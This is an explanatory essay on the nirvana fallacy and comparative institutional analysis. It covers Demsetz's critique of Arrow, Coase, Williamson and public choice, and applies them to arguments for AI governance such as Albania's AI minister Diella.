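# The nirvana fallacy and the comparison of real institutions in AI governance

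## What is the nirvana fallacy?

The nirvana fallacy is the error of comparing a real institution with an ideal one and concluding, only because the real one falls short, that it is inefficient or should be replaced. The economist Harold Demsetz described the error in 1969 and called it the nirvana approach. He recommended instead what scholars now call comparative institutional analysis, which means choosing among arrangements that could actually exist by estimating how each would perform, including its costs and failures. Demsetz had economic policy in mind, but people make the same error about courts, schools and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

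Take a short argument for handing political decisions to an AI:

1. Legislatures act slowly, and lobbyists often get their way in them.
2. An aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues the aims its designers intend, would act quickly and ignore lobbyists.
3. Therefore an aligned AI should decide.

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. The argument compares the legislature as it is, with its lobbyists and mistakes, to an AI as it would be if everything about it had gone well, since calling it "aligned" presupposes success. The argument lacks the premise that an AI people could actually build and install, operated by the people who would really be in charge of it, would on the whole decide better than the legislature does. That premise needs evidence, for instance on how often the system would misjudge and who could correct it afterwards. With such evidence, the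 argument would be respectable. Pointing out the missing premise does not defend the legislature, since nobody has yet made the comparison that could vindicate it.

The same gap appears in more sophisticated arguments. On the LessWrong page *By Strong Default ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human), one writer observes that societies bind officials by fixed rules partly because they fear exceptions would favor the well-connected, and that fixed rules sometimes produce bad results. The writer asks why we should keep the rules if a "benevolent and super-intelligent overlord" is in charge. That is a good question if the overlord really is benevolent, but it leaves open whether any available system fits the description. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) traces the appeal of such arguments to an old premise,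 that "the one who sees more governs better", which also underlies Plato's philosopher-king and central economic planning. The paper objects that even when an AI does detect more than people do, it takes a further step to conclude that the AI has the authority to choose.

### Demsetz's two approaches

Demsetz distinguished two approaches by the choice their users think they face. The blog post *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (Conversable Economist, 2021) reproduces his key sentences. Users of the nirvana approach see a choice "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". They look for discrepancies between the two, and when they find some, "they deduce that the real is inefficient". Users of the comparative approach see a choice between several real arrangements and ask which seems best able to cope with the problem. His immediate target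 was the economist Kenneth Arrow, who, according to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, had shown where markets fall short without showing that actual governments would do better.

Demsetz allowed users of the comparative approach to take an ideal norm as their standard, provided that they measure every practical alternative against it and select the one that seems most likely to minimize the divergence. Practical alternatives are arrangements that people could set up and keep running with the knowledge and resources they actually have. Someone who follows the nirvana approach looks only at the existing arrangement, finds that it falls short of the ideal, and rejects it. But every real arrangement falls short of the ideal, so anyone who applied that rule consistently would have to reject the replacement too.

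Suppose, using invented numbers, that a perfect decision-maker would score 100 and a country's legislature scores 60. If the AI that the country could actually install would score 75, the country has a reason to install it, but if that AI would score 45, the country has a reason not to. The legislature falls 40 points short of perfection in both cases, so that shortfall cannot determine whether to install the AI. An ideal is useful as a measure, but it is a mistake to treat it as a rival option that has no drawbacks, because nobody has ever had to run it.

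Costs matter because removing a flaw uses resources. In another 1969 paper, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3178* (2020), Demsetz wrote that a complete absence of imperfections is efficient only if achieving it costs nothing. A shopkeeper could end theft by searching every customer at the door, but the shop would lose far more in trade than it saved in stock. The better-run shop therefore tolerates a little theft.

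People make this error when arguing against markets and when arguing against governments. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) argues that Demsetz made it himself two years before his famous warning, in work on property rights that claimed to compare institutions but analyzed only one.

### The vocabulary of the comparison

*A Comparative Institutional Approach to Law and Legal Institutions* quotes the economist Douglass North's definition of institutions as the "humanly devised constraints" that structure political, economic and social interaction. Some are formal, such as constitutions and property rights, and others are informal, such as customs and taboos. The queue at a bakery is an informal institution, an unwritten rule that determines who gets the last loaf. Markets and legislatures are much larger sets of formal and informal rules.

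Economists usually begin with Pareto efficiency when judging how well an institution allocates resources. An allocation is Pareto-efficient when no possible change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If one child has an apple but would prefer a banana, and another has a banana but would prefer an apple, the allocation is inefficient until they swap. This standard is modest, because an allocation in which one child holds all the food and wants to keep it is also efficient. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, restated the central theorem that a perfectly competitive economy in equilibrium is Pareto-efficient if a market exists for everything that affects people's well-being. He added that the theorem does not justify accepting what markets produce when the distribution of income is unacceptable. He also noted that its condition fails in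 practice, because no market exists today for most future transactions.

Many of the shortfalls that economists find come from missing markets. One kind is the externality, which Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defense of markets and democracy for the far future, describe as a cost or benefit that the price leaves out because it falls on people outside the deal. When a bar hires a loud band, the two agree on a fee, and the neighbor who cannot sleep has no say in it. Arrow showed that the ordinary theory of markets would cover the neighbor's discomfort if quiet were a commodity with its own price. But such a market rarely forms, often because nobody can supply quiet or clean air to one resident and withhold it from the next.

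A public good is a benefit that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who do not pay. A street lamp is an everyday example, since every resident would rather a neighbor paid for it. Economists more often cite the lighthouse. Arrow pointed out that a lighthouse keeper who knew exactly when each ship would pass could exclude ships that had not paid by switching off the light. But with one lighthouse and one ship at a time, there would be no competition to set the price, and if bargaining is expensive, it may be most efficient to offer the light free.

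Externalities and underprovided public goods are both examples of market failure, in which unregulated exchange produces a worse result than the efficient outcome described by economic theory. Markets can also fail when no third party is affected. If a life insurer cannot tell customers with long life expectancies from those with short ones and charges them all the same rate, the longer-lived buy less insurance, the insurer's losses exceed its forecast, and the rate goes up. Arrow pointed out that this outcome is inefficient, but that compulsory insurance is inefficient too because it typically ignores differences in people's attitudes toward risk. Judging both flawed arrangements by their efficiency, he did not think it obvious in advance that the market was better.

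Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing agreements. Someone selling a used bicycle, for example, has to advertise it, answer messages, haggle and wait for the money. If the bicycle is worth little, the owner doesn't bother to sell it. Arrow treated market failure as the extreme case, in which transaction costs are so high that the market is not worth having. He also insisted that every way of allocating resources has such costs. An agency that takes over from a market may avoid some of them, but it incurs others, such as the cost of studies to estimate demand without any purchases to observe.

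Government failure occurs when public action leaves people worse off than a feasible alternative would, because of poor information, poor incentives or the action's own costs. For example, a town council might cap the number of taxis to please existing taxi owners, leaving passengers waiting for cabs that other drivers would gladly have driven. As Conversable Economist stresses, self-interested legislators enact real policies and self-interested regulators carry them out, which textbook remedies for market failure do not take into account. Market failure is judged against a theoretical optimum rather than the feasible alternatives used to judge government failure. A finding of market failure is therefore not enough to show that a government should step in, because it does not compare the market with what the actual government would do.

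Economists represent the theoretical optimum with the social planner, an imaginary ruler who knows everyone's wants and every available resource, cares only about welfare, and can carry out any plan without cost. A small-scale example is a parent who divides a cake knowing exactly how hungry each child is, has no favorites, and faces no quarrel afterwards. Economists use the planner to work out the best result that resources and technology would permit, then measure real economies against that result. Because the planner is only a device for calculation, nobody needs to ask who would appoint the planner or what would happen if the planner changed.

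An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues the aims its designers or users intend or, in a stronger sense, aims that are good. A system can be aligned in the first sense but not the second. For example, a navigation app that sends its user down a quiet residential street to save two minutes is aligned with the driver but not with the families who live there. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that a system may serve the goals of a company's shareholders well and still be deeply misaligned with the interests of others it affects.

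An AI planner is an AI system with authority to allocate resources or set policy for a society. A program that recommends road repairs to a town council is an adviser, but it would be a planner if its list became the repair budget. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, a forum post, expresses the hope that AI could help organizations reach an expected "99.99" reliability rate of not being corrupt or not telling lies, but that AI would assist the people in charge rather than replace them. The idealized AI planner, which knows what it needs to know, wants what is good for people and stays that way, is the social planner proposed as an actual decision-maker.

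### Two ideas that resemble it

The nirvana fallacy differs from the saying that the perfect is the enemy of the good, though people often treat the two as the same. The saying advises people who hold out for perfection to accept the improvement they can get, so it assumes that the available option is an improvement. Demsetz's approach does not assume this, and it may count against a modest reform if the present arrangement, despite its faults, would do better. The fallacy also does not always lead to inaction. People who would replace the legislature with an aligned AI are ready to give up a working institution for an untried one.

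Ideals still have a use in Demsetz's argument, because without some standard nobody could call one arrangement better than another. A doctor needs an idea of health to choose between two drugs with different side effects, but health is the standard for that choice, not one of the options. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) goes further than Demsetz and calls the search for a perfect institution dangerous in itself, in part because the designers of institutions, including AI systems, have their own interests and blind spots. One can accept Demsetz's argument without accepting this stronger claim.

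### AI in public office

The question has become practical because governments have begun to give AI systems public roles. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar named Diella as a cabinet minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible" (Shehu 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Some voters may be receptive. An Ipsos survey found that 15% of French respondents trust AI assistants and only 8% trust politicians (Chauvin 2026, *Un sondage l'affirme*), although trusting an assistant is not the same as wanting to be governed by one.

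Incorruptibility is a reasonable standard for public purchasing, and anyone who follows Demsetz has to apply it to Diella as well as to the officials. Diella began as a chatbot on the government's online portal, and Shehu found that it was technically still a chatbot in February 2026. The National Agency for Information Society developed the system and manages the state's digital infrastructure. By August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organization. No indictments had followed, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that the software is corrupt. The case is still relevant because the real alternative to Albania's present purchasing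 officials is Diella together with the people who run and maintain it. As of August 2026, the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

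## What did Demsetz argue against Arrow?

Demsetz described the nirvana approach in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), a reply to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow had concluded that competitive markets devote too few resources to research, and that government or some other non-profit body should pay for it. Demsetz argued that the second conclusion does not follow from the first.

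### Why Arrow expected too little invention

Arrow, who counted any production of knowledge as invention, began with risk. Nobody can know in advance how a research project will turn out. A firm that cannot afford to lose the money it puts in will therefore turn down some projects that would pay well on average, unless it can pass part of the risk to someone else.

Arrow imagined a market in "commodity-options" to show what passing on every risk would require. The buyer of a commodity-option pays a fixed sum in advance, and the seller delivers the goods only if a specified event occurs. Suppose a farmer will harvest 1,000 bushels of wheat in a wet year and 400 in a dry one. Before planting, the farmer could sell 1,000 bushels for delivery if the year is wet and 400 if it is dry. The farmer would receive the same income either way and could plant whatever was worth most, while the buyers would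 bear the risk of bad weather. Arrow showed that if people could trade such contracts for every good and every contingency, competition would allocate risk efficiently. Actual economies have only partial substitutes, such as insurance and company shares.

Moral hazard, people's tendency to take less care once someone else will bear the loss, limits what insurers can offer. A fire insurer will not cover a $200,000 warehouse for $500,000, because the owner would profit from a fire. Arrow argued that research is even harder to insure, because a company that could collect compensation for failing to develop a product would have much less reason to succeed.

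Knowledge is also hard to own. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, someone tests a metal and finds that it resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, but the finding may also lead a second inventor to test related metals, and it would be very hard to work out what the second inventor owes the first. Arrow expected basic research to suffer most, because its results are used mainly in further research.

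Finally, sharing knowledge costs almost nothing once someone has it. The ideal price is therefore close to zero, but an inventor who charges nothing cannot recover the cost of the work. Arrow proved that even an inventor who can charge royalties may earn less than the invention could be worth to society, as a made-up example shows. Suppose competing firms sell 100 machine parts at $10 each, which is what the parts cost to make, and an invention would cut that cost to $8. The inventor can charge a royalty of up to $2 a part, because the firms would keep using the old method if the royalty were higher. The royalty brings in $200, and the price stays at $10. If the firms could use the invention free, the price would fall to $8 and buyers would take, say, 120 parts. Buyers of the first 100 would save $200 in total, and the other 20 parts would be worth roughly $20 more to their buyers than they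 cost to make. The invention could therefore be worth about $220 to society but can earn its inventor only $200, so nobody would develop it for profit if doing so cost $210.

Arrow concluded that "optimal allocation to invention" requires finance from government or another agency that does not depend on profit. He pointed out that universities, governments and private individuals already did most basic research.

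### The grass is always greener

Demsetz thought that users of the nirvana approach were especially prone to three fallacies, and he found all three in Arrow's paper. He called one of them "the grass is always greener", the assumption that an unexamined alternative must be better than an arrangement with visible faults. Arrow had studied in detail how markets finance research. Demsetz replied that nobody could learn from this whether government would finance it better, because that depends on how government behaves. *Alligators in Nirvana*, a 2019 speech by Peirce, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, illustrates the mistake with a story from the economist George Stigler. The judge of an opera competition hears the first of two singers make some errors and immediately awards the prize to the second, who has not yet sung.

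If the ideal scores 100 and the market 70, Arrow's analysis explains the missing 30 points. His recommendation of public research funding is sound only if that funding, run by a real legislature and real agencies, would score more than 70, and he had not estimated its score.

Knowing why the market scores 70 helps a little in estimating the score of public funding. A public funder can give its results away, which avoids the loss from charging for knowledge. But the funder needs taxes, and taxes discourage some work and trade. Take the invention that costs $210 to develop and is worth $220 when everyone can use it free. If each dollar of tax causes 10 cents of damage, raising $210 wastes $21, more than the $10 the invention would add. At 3 cents per dollar, the waste is $6.30 and public funding is worthwhile. Economists who favor intervention accept this kind of accounting too. The Fraser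 Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter sympathetic to Demsetz, quotes a 1988 textbook in which Joseph Stiglitz noted that a standard proposal for subsidizing monopolies leaves out the cost of raising the money.

The funder also has to know which inventions deserve support. In a 2011 article excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016), Demsetz made a related criticism of the economist A. C. Pigou, who had proposed taxes and subsidies to correct externalities. He wrote that Pigou relied on a "Nirvana State" that somehow knows the facts and can use them at less cost than private parties.

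The opera story is somewhat unfair to Arrow, who did discuss government in his last few pages. He wrote that officials would find it even harder to decide how much to spend on research than on highways or bridges, and that they could probably do no better than extrapolate from past returns. He also expected them to have trouble getting value for money. Military research contracts typically paid a company's costs plus a fixed fee, which "doubtless" led to abuses, although a company that performed badly risked losing the next contract. He cited an argument by his colleague Charles Hitch that governments are biased against risky research and centralize it too much.

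In a comment printed after Arrow's paper, Hitch compared two arrangements that the US military had used. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, the Army Air Corps flew them against each other, and the winner got a production contract. By the early 1960s, the Air Force chose among drawings and usually reimbursed the cost of preparing them, so companies had a strong incentive to promise too much. Hitch thought the newer system was seriously inefficient, but he recognized that developing a single vehicle could now cost up to $2 billion, more than any aircraft company could risk. He added that complaining about the contracts did no good without a "practical alternative".

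Demsetz acknowledged that Arrow's closing pages described the failings of government, but he complained that these never led Arrow to reconsider whether the market was inefficient. Arrow had already judged it inefficient by comparing it with the ideal, so he treated government's failings as problems for officials to manage once they had taken on the job.

### The free lunch

The second fallacy is to count a missing good as a loss without asking what it would cost to supply. Demsetz's example was the commodity-option. He noted that some of these contracts existed and that there might be a simple reason why there were not more. Suppose that shifting a risk would bring a gain of 5, but drawing up, selling and enforcing the contract would cost 8. The actual economy appears to lose 5 when compared with one where contracts are free, but setting up the contract would leave it 3 worse off. To call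 the contract's absence inefficient, Demsetz wrote, "is to deny that scarcity is relevant to optimality". Demsetz (1964) had already argued that the absence of a market or a price can be consistent with efficiency.

This is a good objection to Arrow's inference, but it does not show that the missing contracts were too expensive, which Demsetz only supposed. The Fraser Institute chapter calls the absence of many commodity-options "a market success", on the ground that markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. That conclusion is too strong. A new kind of contract is itself an invention that competitors can easily copy. If it would cost 3 to design and bring a total gain of 5, a firm might still decline to design it, because the firm would pay the whole 3 and rivals would take much of the 5. Arrow's own theory of invention thus gives a reason why a worthwhile market might fail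 to appear. Treating every missing market as efficient would also invite the charge critics have made against Demsetz, that he defends whatever exists.

The chapter cites the opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange in 1973 as later evidence for Demsetz's side, but it could support either side. Perhaps options trading had only then become cheap enough to be worthwhile, or perhaps it had been worthwhile for years and nobody had organized it. To decide between them, someone would have to estimate what an exchange would have cost in, say, 1960.

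### The people could be different

The third fallacy Demsetz identified is calling an institution inefficient because it would work better if people had different tastes or habits. He saw it in Arrow's treatment of both risk aversion and moral hazard.

Demsetz argued that risk aversion is a preference like any other, so any definition of efficiency has to include it. Someone who takes a safe $50,000 over an even chance of $110,000 or nothing gives up $5,000 on average, but is not making a mistake. Arrow could answer that his argument did not require people to like risk. If 1,000 investors each own a thousandth of each of 1,000 unrelated projects, each investor bears very little risk, and the same cautious people may finance ventures that none of them would have financed alone. Arrow's complaint was that real economies spread risk incompletely. Demsetz's objection that Arrow was assuming different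 people applies only if people's own behavior prevents risk from being spread.

Demsetz's argument is stronger on moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to be less careful. He compared it to the shirking of employees whose boss is not watching, and considered both to be costs of doing business with human beings. He observed that mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it would cost too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for being incomplete. Insurers likewise leave some risks uninsured because covering them would cause too much carelessness. Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) quotes his conclusion. Demsetz wrote that there "may well be" a better arrangement, but Arrow had not demonstrated one, so Arrow's charge of inefficiency "certainly is premature".

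Arrow had described moral hazard as a trade-off. He noted that policies that cover only part of a loss, as medical insurance often does, give up some protection to preserve some incentive to take care. He and Demsetz differed mainly over whether to call the result inefficient.

The comparison with ore is also limited, because a government usually can't dig more cheaply than a mining company but may have ways to reduce carelessness that insurers lack. Neither a car insurer nor a government can see how much each driver drinks, but a government can tax alcohol, and the tax may prevent enough accidents to be worth its cost. Demsetz's test allows for this possibility but requires evidence for it.

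Demsetz applied the same test to officials. He was willing to consider that government might be neutral toward risk and so finance research that private investors avoid, but he wanted proof, because public employees are as likely to be risk-averse as private ones and politicians have their own risks to avoid. In his example, a better postal service seemed technologically possible and economically promising, but politicians feared losing votes if the improvements led to layoffs.

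Arrow thought that government had a "superior risk bearing ability", and he and Demsetz may both have been right. A treasury can spread the loss from a failed project over millions of taxpayers, who will each hardly notice it. But the official who approved the project may lose a career over it, and will decide with that in mind. How cautious officials are is an empirical question, and Ritchie, an economist at the University of the West of England, considers the popular view of their caution debatable in both theory and evidence. He argues that calling governments too cautious assumes that private firms take the right amount of risk, which recent economic history makes hard to believe.

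### How much of Arrow's case survives

Demsetz largely accepted Arrow's explanation of why markets neglect some research. Arrow wrote that a free-enterprise economy would underinvest in it "as compared with an ideal", and Demsetz granted that the market's allocation is not ideal. The weak step in Arrow's argument is from this underinvestment to public finance. Arrow claimed only that public finance was necessary for an optimal allocation, and Demsetz thought this amounted to saying that one must "remove the nonoptimalities" to reach the optimum. A government choosing a research budget needs to know whether spending more would improve on what it has now, which Arrow's claim does not establish.

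Arrow's own material partly answers that for basic research. Firms can sell very little of what basic research produces, and they can profit from it only by keeping others from using it, which slows further research. A public or charitable funder can publish everything. Universities and governments had been financing such work for decades, so the alternative was clearly feasible, and Arrow cited a study of hybrid corn as an encouraging sign that economists could calculate the returns on research. These are fairly good reasons to expect public funding of basic research to work better than leaving it to firms, though Arrow did not estimate by how much. The case is weaker for research close to a saleable product, where a patent lets a firm capture more of the value.

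Private actors do not underinvest in every kind of knowledge either. Hirshleifer (1971) distinguished foreknowledge from discovery and argued that the two differ in both the private incentives to seek them and the conditions for efficiency. A trader who learns of a coming drought a day before everyone else can make a fortune in wheat without adding to the harvest. People may well spend too much on getting such news first.

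Demsetz could fault Arrow's reasoning without showing that markets finance research better than governments do, and he did not show it. But when he made a recommendation himself, he had to show that it would work better than the alternative. Near the end of the article, he argued that abolishing a legal monopoly was a credible way to increase wealth, because governments can do it and market competition "operates in fairly predictable ways". He did not think replacing markets because of moral hazard was credible, since nobody could yet predict how the government bodies that replaced them would behave. The contrast is reasonable, but competition is more predictable in some industries than in others, so Demsetz's own standard calls for evidence in each case. His earlier work on utilities had at least specified a real alternative to regulation, in which companies would bid for the right to serve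 a town by promising low prices. Oliver Williamson later checked this scheme against experience with cable television franchises.

### Later uses in antitrust and securities regulation

Later writers have often used the argument against government intervention, not always making the comparison Demsetz asked for. Hazlett's *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"* directs it at Lina Khan and Tim Wu, legal scholars who called for tougher antitrust action against large technology companies. Khan, who became chair of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2021, had argued that Amazon has a conflict of interest because it hosts independent sellers and also competes with them. Hazlett replies that independent sellers have joined the site in large numbers, and that Amazon's own share of sales there fell from 97% in 1997 to 42% in 2018. He also compares Amazon with a real alternative, eBay, which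 has no such conflict because it sells no goods of its own. Independent sellers still sold about twice as much through Amazon.

That compares two existing institutions, and it is evidence against the claim that Amazon treats its sellers so badly that they would be better off on a site without the conflict. But Khan and Wu wanted to change the rules for Amazon or break it up, and Hazlett does not estimate how sellers or shoppers would fare under either change. His evidence on diapers has a similar gap. Khan had argued that Amazon forced a smaller rival, the owner of Diapers.com, to sell itself in 2010 and then ended some discounts. Hazlett reports that online prices of leading diaper brands fell by about 18% after inflation between 2010 and 2019. The price record alone is not enough to determine whether they would have fallen more or less if the rival had stayed independent.

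Hazlett asks whether any option is better than Amazon's strategy "short of Nirvana", and answers that Amazon would have had an incentive to find it. But Amazon's incentive is to find what is most profitable for itself, and his opponents doubt that this is also best for everyone else. He is more persuasive about airlines, where he compares a real regulator with what replaced it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board used to set fares, and passengers gained about $20 billion a year after its abolition in 1985. However, a board that fixed prices is only a rough guide to how a court-ordered breakup would turn out.

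Peirce applied the argument to her own agency. Its Order Protection Rule requires stock trades to take place at the best displayed price, whichever exchange displays it. She conceded that traders had not always chosen well before the rule, but said the result was "likely not any more efficient". She argued that the rule stopped traders from weighing considerations other than price and gave companies an artificial incentive to operate exchanges. Both drawbacks are plausible, but she did not weigh them against the money investors saved by getting better prices, so her conclusion rests on her judgment.

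Her other example was a proposal to exempt some small companies with low revenues from having an auditor attest to their internal financial controls. She suggested that an investor in a young biotechnology company might prefer that the money go to another scientist, and some investors surely would. To judge the exemption, the agency would need to compare what the companies saved with what investors lost through errors or fraud that an auditor would have caught.

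In the same speech, Peirce said the agency's staff should make such comparisons by identifying the problem, describing what would happen without a new rule, estimating the costs and benefits of each reasonable solution, including market-based ones, and deciding how to measure later whether the chosen solution worked. Demsetz would have had little objection to that procedure. But Peirce also held, following the political theorist Anthony de Jasay, that regulators should bear the burden of proof whenever they restrict people's freedom to make contracts. That presumption needs a separate defense based on the value of liberty, because Demsetz's argument favors neither regulation nor the market before someone has compared them.

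## How can real institutions be compared?

Coase called for such comparisons five years before Demsetz's article on Arrow. Ronald Coase was the economist who made transaction costs central to the study of institutions, and in 1964 he complained that economists had a category called "market failure" but none called "government failure". In a passage that Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, quotes at length, Coase wrote that the choice is always between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures". He thought the main question was how the alternatives would work in practice. Later scholars have answered it in different ways, but most of them follow roughly these steps:

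1. List the arrangements that people could actually set up. A town unhappy with its garbage collection might keep its own crews, hire a contractor, or let each household find a hauler.
2. Choose one measure for all of them, such as the yearly cost to residents, counting missed collections as a cost.
3. Estimate how each arrangement would fail, making the same assumptions about people each time. If the contractor might cut corners, so might the town's foreman.
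4. Add the cost of moving from the present arrangement to each of the others.
5. Compare the totals.

### Choosing a measure

According to Cole, Coase usually asked about small changes, such as whether to reorganize an agency or amend one provision of a statute. Cole also credits him with the first useful common measure for institutions, transaction costs, which allows haggling in a market to be compared with paperwork in an agency.

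People can observe these costs only for the arrangement they have chosen. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, point out that this left the merits of every untried alternative to speculation. In the 1970s, Williamson developed a way around the problem, which was to predict which kinds of transaction would be expensive under which arrangement and then check the predictions against existing arrangements. He paid most attention to asset specificity, the degree to which equipment or skills lose value in any other use. For example, a cable laid under one city's streets cannot be sent to serve a customer elsewhere the way a truck can. Once the cable is laid, the company and the city depend on each other, and either can hold out for better terms.

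Cost is the wrong measure for comparing institutions on some tasks. In a 1999 article, Williamson asked whether a private firm could conduct a country's foreign affairs. According to a set of reading notes titled *Williamson (1999)* (2016), he thought loyalty and honest communication mattered so much in foreign affairs that a public bureau's excess operating costs were almost irrelevant. Cost is a suitable measure for garbage collection, but using it to compare foreign ministries would probably lead to a bad choice.

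Djankov and four co-authors proposed a broader measure in *The New Comparative Economics* (2003). They compared institutions by their total losses from "disorder" and "dictatorship", with the smallest total being best. Disorder is harm that private people do to each other, such as theft, fraud and monopoly pricing. Dictatorship is harm that the state and its officials do, such as seizing property or demanding bribes. A society can control business through private discipline such as reputation, through lawsuits, through regulation or through state ownership. Each gives the state more power than the one before, so losses from disorder tend to fall and losses from dictatorship tend to rise.

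Suppose a country wants safe meat. If it relies on lawsuits, it loses 30 to disorder and 5 to dictatorship, for a total of 35. With inspectors, the losses are 12 and 15, and with state-owned slaughterhouses they are 8 and 40. Inspectors are the best choice, with a total of 27. But if the country's inspectors extort money from honest butchers, and this raises the loss to dictatorship from 15 to 30, the total for inspectors rises to 42 and lawsuits become the best choice. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find, because someone would have to decide how much private fraud is as bad as one wrongful confiscation. The scheme still helps explain why two countries with the same problem might reasonably choose different solutions.

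### The same people in every institution

In 1962, the economist James Buchanan objected that economists examined the imperfections of markets and neglected those of politics. He was a founder of public choice, which uses the tools of economics to study politics. On the blog Cafe Hayek, Donald Boudreaux quotes Buchanan as calling the refusal to examine what is politically possible "incomplete scholarship". Voters can be as self-interested as officials. Suppose a park would cost each of five households $50 in taxes. It is worth $60 to each of the three households beside it and nothing to the other two. The three vote for the park and gain $10 each, but the five together pay $250 for something worth $180.

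Demsetz criticized Pigou for assuming an ideal state, but Fabella and Fabella (2016), in *Re-thinking market failure in the light of the imperfect state*, show that Pigou had already given much the same warning. In 1912 he wrote that it was not enough to contrast private enterprise with "the best adjustments that economists in their studies can imagine". In 1935 he listed what to check before recommending state action, including whether officials are competent, would refuse bribes, and could resist powerful interests. He expected the answers to vary between countries and over time.

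Pennington (2017), in *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets*, turns the requirement of equal treatment into a general test, which he calls robust political economy. He assumes that people everywhere know little, often without realizing what they are missing, and that some of them will abuse any power they get. An analyst who blames one arrangement's failure on ignorance or selfishness must allow for as much of it in the rival arrangement, a rule Pennington calls "analytical symmetry". He also points out that central planning would be as efficient as a free market if information were perfect, so a model that assumes it is perfect gives no reason to prefer either.

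Pennington concludes that markets should have priority, mainly because people can leave an arrangement they dislike and others can offer a new one, which exposes mistakes. Jack Knight and James Johnson reply that competition selects good institutions only where nobody has much bargaining power. They prefer to monitor and choose institutions through democratic debate, because it forces people to defend and revise their views. The test alone cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on how easily dissatisfied people can leave in practice and how often voters notice and correct mistakes.

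The legal scholar Neil Komesar compares institutions by looking at who takes part in them. Markets, legislatures and courts all respond to the people who use them, but using them takes money, time and knowledge, so people missing from one institution are often missing from its replacement too. Suppose a sugar tariff costs ten million households $10 each and brings fifty producers $1.6 million each. Households lose $100 million in total and producers gain only $80 million, but the producers will hire lobbyists, while few households will learn of the tariff. Moving the decision to the courts may not help, since no household would hire a lawyer over $10 either.

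Komesar made a related argument about land regulation, which Cole recounts. The legal scholar Richard Epstein wanted courts to order compensation far more often when regulation reduces the value of someone's property. Komesar replied that courts could hear only a small fraction of the resulting claims unless the judiciary grew so large that its basic character changed. Taxpayers in general would also fund the compensation, while the interest groups that had pushed for the regulation would pay nothing. He concluded that even most property owners might be better off with the legislature's mistakes than with Epstein's proposal. His argument depends on the courts' capacity, so an estimate of the number of claims could strengthen or weaken it. Epstein's proposal needed such an estimate too, because a right to compensation is worth little to an owner whose case is never heard.

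### The cost of change

Williamson included the cost of change in his criterion of remediableness. He presumed an existing practice efficient if "no superior feasible alternative can be described and implemented with expected net gain". A critic therefore has to describe a feasible alternative and show that its expected benefits exceed the costs of introducing it. For example, a hospital's new records system may do better than the old one in a trial, but not by enough to justify moving ten million files. The presumption is controversial because it can seem to protect whatever exists. The reading notes on the 1999 article list exceptions, such as unacceptable starting conditions.

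Fabella and Fabella put the criterion into a formula in which intervention is worthwhile if welfare afterwards, minus the cost of intervening, is higher than welfare now. In their example, two people bargain over 18 units of a good and end up with 2 and 16. The Fabellas measure welfare by adding the square roots of the two shares, so that an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. The bargain scores about 5.41, and an equal split would score 6. Equalizing the shares is worthwhile if it costs the state 0.20 to gather the facts and overcome the richer person's resistance, but not if it costs more than 0.60.

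Most economists would say the market had failed in both cases, because a better division was technically possible. The Fabellas call that a "proto-failure". They reserve "market failure" for a proto-failure that the state in question can correct with a net gain, and they call the rest "RC-efficient", after the remediableness condition. A monopoly might therefore be a market failure in Berlin but RC-efficient in Djibouti, and it could become a market failure there too once the government grew more capable. They hope the new labels will put the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene. Their formula is more even-handed, since they also count it as a failure when a state declines the most valuable correction it could make.

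Their model treats the result of an intervention as known, but governments usually have to gamble. Suppose a program costs 8, brings a gain of 25 if it works, and causes a further loss of 10 if it misfires. The expected result is:

(chance of success × 25) − (chance of misfiring × 10) − 8

At a 60% chance of success, the program yields 15 − 4 − 8 = 3 on average. At 50%, it yields 12.5 − 5 − 8 = −0.5. The flaw in the market is the same in both cases, but the program is worth running only in the first. It breaks even at a little over 51%, so an official who overestimates a 50% chance by two points would approve a program that should not go ahead. The calculation also assumes that later gains can offset a loss, which may be wrong when a mistake is permanent.

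### Competition for a monopoly

Demsetz's own proposal for utilities is a good test of the method because others worked out in detail how it would operate, and at least one city tried something close to it. Some services are cheapest when a single company supplies them, since a second set of pipes or wires would be wasteful. Economists call this a natural monopoly. A company without rivals can overcharge, so in the United States a public commission usually regulated its prices.

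In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), Demsetz argued that a single supplier need not charge a monopoly price if companies first bid for the franchise and it goes to the one offering the lowest price per unit. If a town instead sold the franchise to the highest bidder, the winner would be paying for permission to overcharge. Demsetz's example was a yearly contract to make automobile license plates. He expected the winning price to be very close to the cost of production if there were enough bidders and they did not collude. Crocker and Masten found a similar idea in the work of Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 wanted companies to compete to supply whole cities with water and sewers.

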